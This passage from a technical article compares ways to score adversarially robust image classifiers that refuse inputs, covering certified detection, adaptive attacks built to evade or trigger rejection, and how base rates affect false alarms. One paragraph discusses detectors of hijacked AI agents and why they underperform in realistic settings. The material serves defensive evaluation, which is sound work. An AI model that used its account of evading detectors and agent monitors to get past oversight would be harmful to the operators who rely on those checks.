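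A network that gets 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, may get 70% on CIFAR-100, which has 100. Pang and colleagues infer that accuracy on a 20-class task should fall in between, so 70% to 90% of test images should have an accurate enough correction. This is a rough analogy, and they concede that more classes don't always make a task harder.

The larger problem is that this estimate doesn't require the correction to stay accurate when an attacker searches for an error. To judge whether it would, Pang and colleagues suggest looking at how well classifiers with robustness guarantees perform. The one in Tramèr's comparison had a guaranteed accuracy of 33% at 8/255 on ten classes. By analogy, the correction would stay accurate throughout the allowed region for perhaps a third of images, or fewer with 20 classes. Theorem 2 makes it plausible that a network can learn the correction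 for ordinary test images, but gives little reason to think that learning a robust one is easier than Tramèr suggests.

### Certified detection

Certified detection uses a proof instead of an attack. A certified detector refuses every input that is within $\varepsilon$ of a clean image and gets a different label from that image. A detector that refused every input, including clean images, would also qualify, so a detection rate of 100% means little without the false positive rate, which here is the share of clean images refused.

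Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, build such a detector from two quantities. The margin $q(x)$ is the score of the predicted class minus that of the runner-up. The Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how fast the network's scores can change: if the input moves a distance $d$, the scores move by at most $Ld$. For any attack that changes the label of $x$ by moving it to $\hat{x}$,

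$$q(x) + q(\hat{x}) \le \sqrt{2}\, L\, \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2 .$$

Suppose an attack changes the label from "dog" to "cat". The score for "dog" was at least $q(x)$ above the score for "cat" before the attack and is at least $q(\hat{x})$ below it afterwards, so the gap between them has changed by at least $q(x) + q(\hat{x})$. An attack within $\varepsilon$ can change this gap by at most $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$. Since the margin $q(x)$ is never negative, the margin $q(\hat{x})$ must also be at most $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$. A detector can therefore catch every successful attack within $\varepsilon$, without using $q(x)$, by rejecting every input with a margin of at most $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$.

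Zhang and colleagues tested this on SortNet, a network designed so that $L$ is 1, with CIFAR-10 images:

| $\ell_2$ limit | Attacks detected (%) | Clean images refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10.5 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 31.5 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 58.5 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 95.0 |

At 0.5, roughly Pang and colleagues' $\ell_2$ limit, the detector has to refuse more than half of the clean images to provide its guarantee. Zhang and colleagues' discussion gives 35% to 41% for this detector, but those figures match two approximate versions in their results. Zhang and colleagues also report a refusal rate of 86.0% for a baseline that refuses inputs whose label isn't guaranteed to stay the same within 0.5. By their formulas, the detector's rule and the baseline's are identical if they use the same constants, so the improvement over the baseline must come from how the baseline computes its guarantee.

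The rule is also stricter than it needs to be for some purposes. It accepts a clean image only if the margin is above $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$, in which case no attack within $\varepsilon$ could change the label. If the tester halves the threshold, the system accepts any clean image with a margin above $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon/2$. By the inequality, any successful attack on that image has a margin below the new threshold, so the system still refuses the attack. This is Tramèr's factor of two again. At a limit of 1.0, halving the threshold would reduce refusals of clean images from 95.0% to 58.5%. The drawback is that an attacker may be able to turn an image that the system refuses when clean into an accepted mistake.

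### Certified detection on ordinary networks

For most networks, nobody knows a useful value of $L$. Zhang and colleagues estimate it separately for each input $z$, by running a ten-step attack on $z$ within $\varepsilon$ to get a second point $z'$. Let $q$ now be the margin of the class predicted for $z$, so that $q(z')$ is negative if another class has overtaken it. In the simpler of their two detectors, the estimate is

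$$L' = \frac{q(z) - q(z')}{\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon},$$

and the detector refuses $z$ if $q(z) + q(z') \le \sqrt{2}L'\varepsilon$. Substituting the estimate leaves $q(z') \le 0$. The detector therefore refuses an input exactly when its own ten-step attack can change the label or bring it to a tie.

On VGG16, a network with ordinary training, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

| $\ell_2$ limit | Attacks detected (%) | Attacks detected with a guarantee (%) | Clean images refused (%) |
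|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 63.2 | 15.3 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 83.4 | 74.8 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 82.6 | 92.7 |

The guarantee applies only when $L'$ is large enough, and checking that requires the clean image. A tester can therefore count the guaranteed detections, but an operator without the clean image can't tell which rejections the guarantee covers.

At a limit of 0.5, adversarial training reduced the share of clean images refused from 92.7% to 29.8%, with 98.4% of attacks detected. The method does much worse under an $\ell_\infty$ limit. At 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit, Zhang and colleagues' other detector caught every attack on the ordinary VGG16 but refused 90.5% of clean images.

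They also ran an adaptive attack that makes the wrong class's margin as large as possible. The simpler detector still caught every successful attack on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet, at a limit of 0.1, it caught only 87.4%. It missed the other 12.6% because its own ten-step attack was too weak to change their labels back.

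## Other ways to score a classifier that can refuse

A detector that refuses 95% of clean images is useless to most operators, however many attacks it catches. TPR-95 accuracy excludes refused images, and ROC-AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so neither sets a penalty for refusing an image. Other scores do, and they can lead to quite different conclusions about the same system.

In an invented test with 25 images, the classifier labels 20 correctly when they are clean, and the threshold keeps 19 of those 20. An adaptive attack may change each pixel value by up to 8 levels, and searches for a version of each image that the system accepts and mislabels. In this example, the attack always finds such a version if one exists. For images without one, the tester also looks for the smallest change that makes the system refuse.

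| Images | Clean image | Attacked version | Smallest change that gets a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | right, accepted | right, accepted | none within 8 levels |
| 4 | right, accepted | right, refused | 2 levels |
| 2 | right, accepted | right, refused | 6 levels |
| 5 | right, accepted | wrong, accepted | not needed |
| 3 | wrong, accepted | wrong, accepted | not needed |
| 3 | refused | refused | no change needed |

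The system refuses three images even when they are clean, and the classifier labels one of them correctly and two wrongly. Among the attacked images, the system accepts eight correct labels and eight wrong ones, so its TPR-95 accuracy is 50%.

### Counting every version an attacker could submit

TPR-95 accuracy uses one version of each image, the one the attack returned. An attacker who wants wrong answers can submit any allowed version, including the original. Stutz and colleagues therefore use a thresholded robust error. For a rejector with score $M$ and threshold $\tau$, a predicted label $\hat{y}$ and a threat model $S$, it is

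$$\text{RErr}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_n \max_{\delta \in S} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}(x_n+\delta) \ne y_n \text{ and } M(x_n+\delta) \ge \tau]}{\sum_n \max_{\delta \in S} \mathbf{1}[M(x_n+\delta) \ge \tau]} .$$

The numerator counts images with at least one allowed version that the system accepts and mislabels. The denominator counts images with at least one allowed version that the system accepts, whatever label it assigns.

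Nobody can check every version, so Stutz and colleagues check two, the clean image and the attacked one. In the invented test, the system accepts at least one of these versions for 22 images and gives an accepted version the wrong label for 8 of them, so the error is 8/22, or 36.4%. If one of the three refused images had another version that the system accepted and labelled correctly, the exact denominator would be 23, and the two-version score would be slightly too high. A real attack also misses some mistakes, which makes the score too low.

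An error of 36.4% corresponds to an accuracy of 63.6%, well above the TPR-95 accuracy of 50%. The difference comes from the six images that the attack made the system refuse without changing their predicted labels. TPR-95 accuracy counts these refusals as failures, although the system gave no wrong answers on these images. Thresholded robust error keeps them in the denominator because the system accepts them when clean.

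Three of the eight mistakes were there before the attack. Stutz and colleagues also report a false positive rate that leaves such images out of the count of mistakes, and the choice affects their comparison on CIFAR-10. These are the results in percent at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.03, with the threshold set to keep 99% of correctly classified clean images:

| Training | False positive rate | Thresholded robust error |
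|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, half clean images | 47.6 | 62.7 |
| Adversarial, attacked images only | 42.3 | 59.9 |
| TRADES | 28.9 | 43.5 |
| CCAT | 59.9 | 68.4 |

CCAT's false positive rate is 12.3 points higher than that of adversarial training on half clean images, but its thresholded robust error is only 5.7 points higher because it makes fewer mistakes on clean images. The false positive rate better measures the harm an attacker can add, while thresholded robust error better measures how often an accepted answer could be wrong for any reason.

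### Counting refusals of clean images

A system could improve its thresholded robust error by refusing its hardest images, because an image drops out of both counts if the system refuses every version of it. The threshold rule limits this only for images that the classifier labels correctly.

The robust error with detection, which Tramèr used to check published claims, keeps every image in the denominator:

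$$R_{\text{det}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \max_{\delta \in S} \mathbf{1}[\,x_n \text{ refused or mislabelled, or } x_n+\delta \text{ accepted and mislabelled}\,] .$$

Here, refusing a clean image counts as an error, but refusing an altered one does not. The invented system fails on the eight images where it accepts an input and mislabels it, and on the three whose clean versions it refuses, which gives 11/25, or 44%. Two of those three refusals withheld a wrong label, but they still count as errors because the user got no right answer.

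With this score, adding a rejector can make a classifier's result worse. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* measured an adversarially trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with and without refusals based on confidence. At 8/255, refusing raised robust accuracy (one minus the robust error) from 47.6% to 50.0%, but at 16/255 it lowered robust accuracy from 10.8% to 10.5%. A threshold that keeps 95% of correct predictions on clean images refuses the other 5%, and those refusals count as errors. The rejector has to catch enough mistakes to make up for these errors, except those on images where an attack would have succeeded anyway.

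Because refusals of altered images are free, two systems with nearly the same robust accuracy can behave very differently under attack. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads are Actually Better than One*, print the share of refused inputs next to each robust accuracy. On handwritten digits, an adversarially trained classifier with a rejector had a robust accuracy of 96.8% and refused 85.2% of inputs. Their own method, which retrains the classifier on the unlabelled test images before labelling them, had a robust accuracy of 97.2% and refused 12.6%. (For the retrained classifier, a refusal counts as an error only if the attacker left the image unchanged, so the definitions differ slightly.)

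### Refusals have a cost

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* objects to scoring that doesn't penalize refusals. If a self-driving car refuses to read a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign, a person may have to adjust the speed. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the service can do so by causing refusals.

CCAT's scores don't reflect how easily a small change can make it refuse an image. On handwritten digits with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.4, it refused only 1.82% of clean images and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.50%. But for 99.30% of the test images, it refused at least one version changed by no more than 0.02, a twentieth of the limit. A change of that size is about 5 levels out of 255 and leaves the digits perfectly readable.

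The paper's alternative is the total robust loss, which charges for refusals according to the size of the change. For an image $x_n$ and a change $\delta$, the loss is

$$\ell_n(\delta) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the system accepts and mislabels } x_n+\delta,\\ r(\lVert\delta\rVert) & \text{if it refuses } x_n+\delta,\\ 0 & \text{if it accepts } x_n+\delta \text{ with the right label.} \end{cases}$$

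The total robust loss is the average, over images, of the loss from the attacker's worst change to each image. The rejection loss $r$ is highest for a clean image and never increases as the change grows. A step rejection loss is 1 for changes up to a fraction $\alpha_0$ of the limit $\varepsilon$ and 0 for larger ones. A ramp rejection loss, $(1 - \lVert\delta\rVert/\varepsilon)^k$, falls gradually to zero at the limit.

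With the ramp price and $k=1$, refusing a 2-level change in the invented test costs 0.75, and refusing a 6-level change costs 0.25. The total robust loss is

$$\frac{11 + 4 \times 0.75 + 2 \times 0.25}{25} = 0.58 .$$

Different operators would penalize refusals differently, so the paper also recommends publishing a curve that all of them can use. Let $R(\alpha)$ be the share of images for which the system refuses or mislabels some version within $\alpha\varepsilon$, or accepts and mislabels some version within $\varepsilon$. The robustness curve plots $1-R(\alpha)$ for $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. $R$ equals the robust error with detection at $\alpha=0$ and includes every refusal within $\varepsilon$ as an error at $\alpha=1$.

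For the invented system, $R(\alpha)$ starts at 0.44, rises to 0.60 at $\alpha = 0.25$, where the 2-level refusals begin to count, and to 0.68 at $\alpha = 0.75$. The loss for a step price is simply $R(\alpha_0)$. For the ramp it is $k\int_0^1 R(\alpha)(1-\alpha)^{k-1}\,d\alpha$, which for $k=1$ is the area under $R$:

$$0.25 \times 0.44 + 0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.25 \times 0.68 = 0.58 .$$

The argument for a penalty that shrinks as the alteration grows is that a slightly altered image is usually still easy to classify, while refusing a heavily altered one may be the best possible outcome. That is a fair standard for judging a classifier, but it doesn't measure harm very well, because the driver has to step in after any refusal, however much the image was altered.

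### How RR fares when refusals cost something

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* compared seven systems on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-20 and 1,000 attacked images. Each confidence or R-Con threshold kept 95% of correctly classified clean images in a separate set. RCD gives the classifier an extra output class for refusals. CPR, the paper's own method, runs ten steps of PGD on each input within about 1.4 levels and refuses if the predicted label changes. The ramp price in the table uses $k=2$, and lower numbers are better:

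| System | $R(0)$, 8/255 | $R(0.05)$, 8/255 | Ramp, 8/255 | $R(0)$, 16/255 | Ramp, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-based, confidence | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.507 | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| TRADES, confidence | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.849 | 0.849 |
| CCAT, confidence | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.912 | 0.998 |
| RCD | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| PGD-based, RR | 0.512 | 0.513 | 0.518 | 0.887 | 0.887 |
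| PGD-based, CPR | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.443 | 0.829 | 0.836 |
| TRADES, CPR | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.438 | 0.781 | 0.787 |

The attacks on RR targeted R-Con directly. To find accepted mistakes, they raised $A(x') \cdot f(x')[j]$ for each wrong class $j$ in turn. This product equals R-Con once $j$ is the predicted class. To find refusals, they lowered R-Con. Each search ran for 200 steps from several starting points, with three step sizes, and the test for accepted mistakes also included AutoAttack. An image counted as lost if any attempt succeeded.

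RR does slightly worse than plain confidence at 8/255 and 0.8 points better at 16/255, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Penalizing refusals barely changes RR's results, so it seldom refuses a slightly altered image that it would otherwise classify correctly. CCAT's loss at 8/255 rises from 0.723 to 1.000 once it is penalized for refusing images altered by no more than 5% of the limit.

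CCAT's results also depend on the attack. At 16/255 on SVHN, its robust accuracy with detection was 62.3% under a version of the backtracking attack that Stutz and colleagues had used, but 9.1% under a new attack that targeted each wrong class with several step sizes. Under all the attacks together, it was 5.5%, compared with 11.8% for adversarial training with plain confidence. CCAT's apparent advantage on SVHN at larger perturbation limits therefore came from testing with weaker attacks.

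CPR's 7.9-point lead over RR at 8/255, with the same kind of adversarial training, is too large to be due to chance in the choice of images, but it depends on how refusals are penalized. If every refusal within the limit counts as an error, PGD-based training with CPR has a robust accuracy of at most 44.4%, below the 47.6% of the same classifier with no rejector. On handwritten digits at a limit of 0.3, PGD-based training with CPR beats the same training with confidence-based rejection by 0.039 to 0.084 if refusals of altered images are not penalized, but loses by 0.133 to 0.097 under the ramp penalty.

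### When attacks are rare

An operator may want to treat a refusal as a warning of an attack. How often the warning is right depends on how common attacks are, which none of these scores reflects.

Suppose a system receives one million inputs, of which 1,000 are attacked. A detector catches 90% of the attacks and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean inputs. It raises 900 real alarms and 49,950 false ones, so only 900 of its 50,850 alarms are real, or 1.8%. Catching every attack would raise this only to 2.0%. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, use the general formula. If a share $\pi$ of inputs are attacked, the detector catches a share $d$ of those and raises a false alarm on a share $a$ of the rest, then the share of alarms that are real is

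$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)a} .$$

The invented system refuses 9 of its 25 attacked images and 3 of its 25 clean ones, so 9 of its 12 refusals, or 75%, come from attacked images. If only one input in 1,000 were attacked, then at the same refusal rates 0.3% of refusals would come from attacked images.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces awareness of this problem to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on detecting computer intrusions, and finds that most machine-learning detectors in that field still raise a false alarm on about one harmless event in 100. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, gives the same warning about false alarms but sets its detector's threshold to allow them on 5% of legitimate images.

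Abbasi and colleagues measured the effect on detectors of hijacked AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. One detector with an AUC of 0.879 raised 12.2 false alerts for every real one when 2% of sessions were attacked. In the eleven earlier evaluations they examined, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, so this problem would hardly have shown.

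Refusing a clean image is always a false alarm if the rejector is meant to detect attacks, but not if it is meant to catch mistakes and the classifier would have mislabeled the image. The ResNet-20 that refuses on confidence rejected 13.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Its base accuracy of 84.84% and its accuracy of 90.55% on accepted images imply that it would have mislabeled about half of the rejected images, or about 6.9% of all clean images.

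### How many clean images it takes

When attacks are rare, most alarms will be false unless the detector's false-alarm rate is far below 5%, and measuring such a low rate takes many images. If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ independent clean images, its true false-alarm rate $a$ is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, since $(1-a)^n$ falls to 0.05 when $a \approx 3/n$. Estimating the rate to within about 20% of its value takes roughly 100 false alarms.

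With one input in 1,000 attacked and 90% of attacks caught, the requirements are:

| Alarms that are real | False-alarm rate needed | Clean images needed if none raises an alarm | Clean images needed for an estimate within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 5% | 60 | 2,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,110 | 3,300 | 111,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 9,990 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 99% | 1 in 110,000 | 330,000 | 11 million |

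The whole CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, too few to show that a detector meets the 90% requirement even if it raises no false alarms. VoteAlign, with 27 false alarms in 100,000, falls between the 50% and 90% rows.

The clean images also have to resemble those the system will receive in use. In the test by Abbasi and colleagues, changing only the share of harmless sessions that looked suspicious raised the share of alerts that were real from 3.9% to 11.7%.

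A threshold chosen to give one false-alarm rate can give a different rate on new images. For example, the threshold for the ResNet-20 that refuses on confidence refused 5% of correctly classified images in the set used to choose it, but the model's published accuracies imply that it refused about 7.1% of correctly classified images in the test set. Because these rates can differ, *PASA* (2024), another paper on detecting adversarial examples, reports both the target rate and the rate on the test set.

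### What to publish with the scores

A reader can compute most of these scores from a paper that gives five things:

- Base accuracy on clean images and under each attack.
- The data used to set the threshold: how many images, whether they were clean or attacked, the target rate, and the rate on the test images.
- The shares of right and wrong labels that the system accepts, separately for clean and attacked images.
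- The rule for choosing among restarts, and whether a failed attack returns an altered image or the original.
- Results for each image: the true label, then the predicted label, the rejector's score and the size of the change for the clean image and every attacked version.

The per-image results are the most useful, because they let a reader move the threshold, change the restart rule or redefine the positives without running the attack again. With ten restarts on 10,000 images, they fill a table of only 110,000 rows. Readers who just want a different threshold can use a graph like the one in *Deep neural rejection against adversarial examples*, which plots accuracy under attack against the share of clean images wrongly refused. The robustness curve needs one more experiment, an attack that looks for the smallest change that makes the system refuse.
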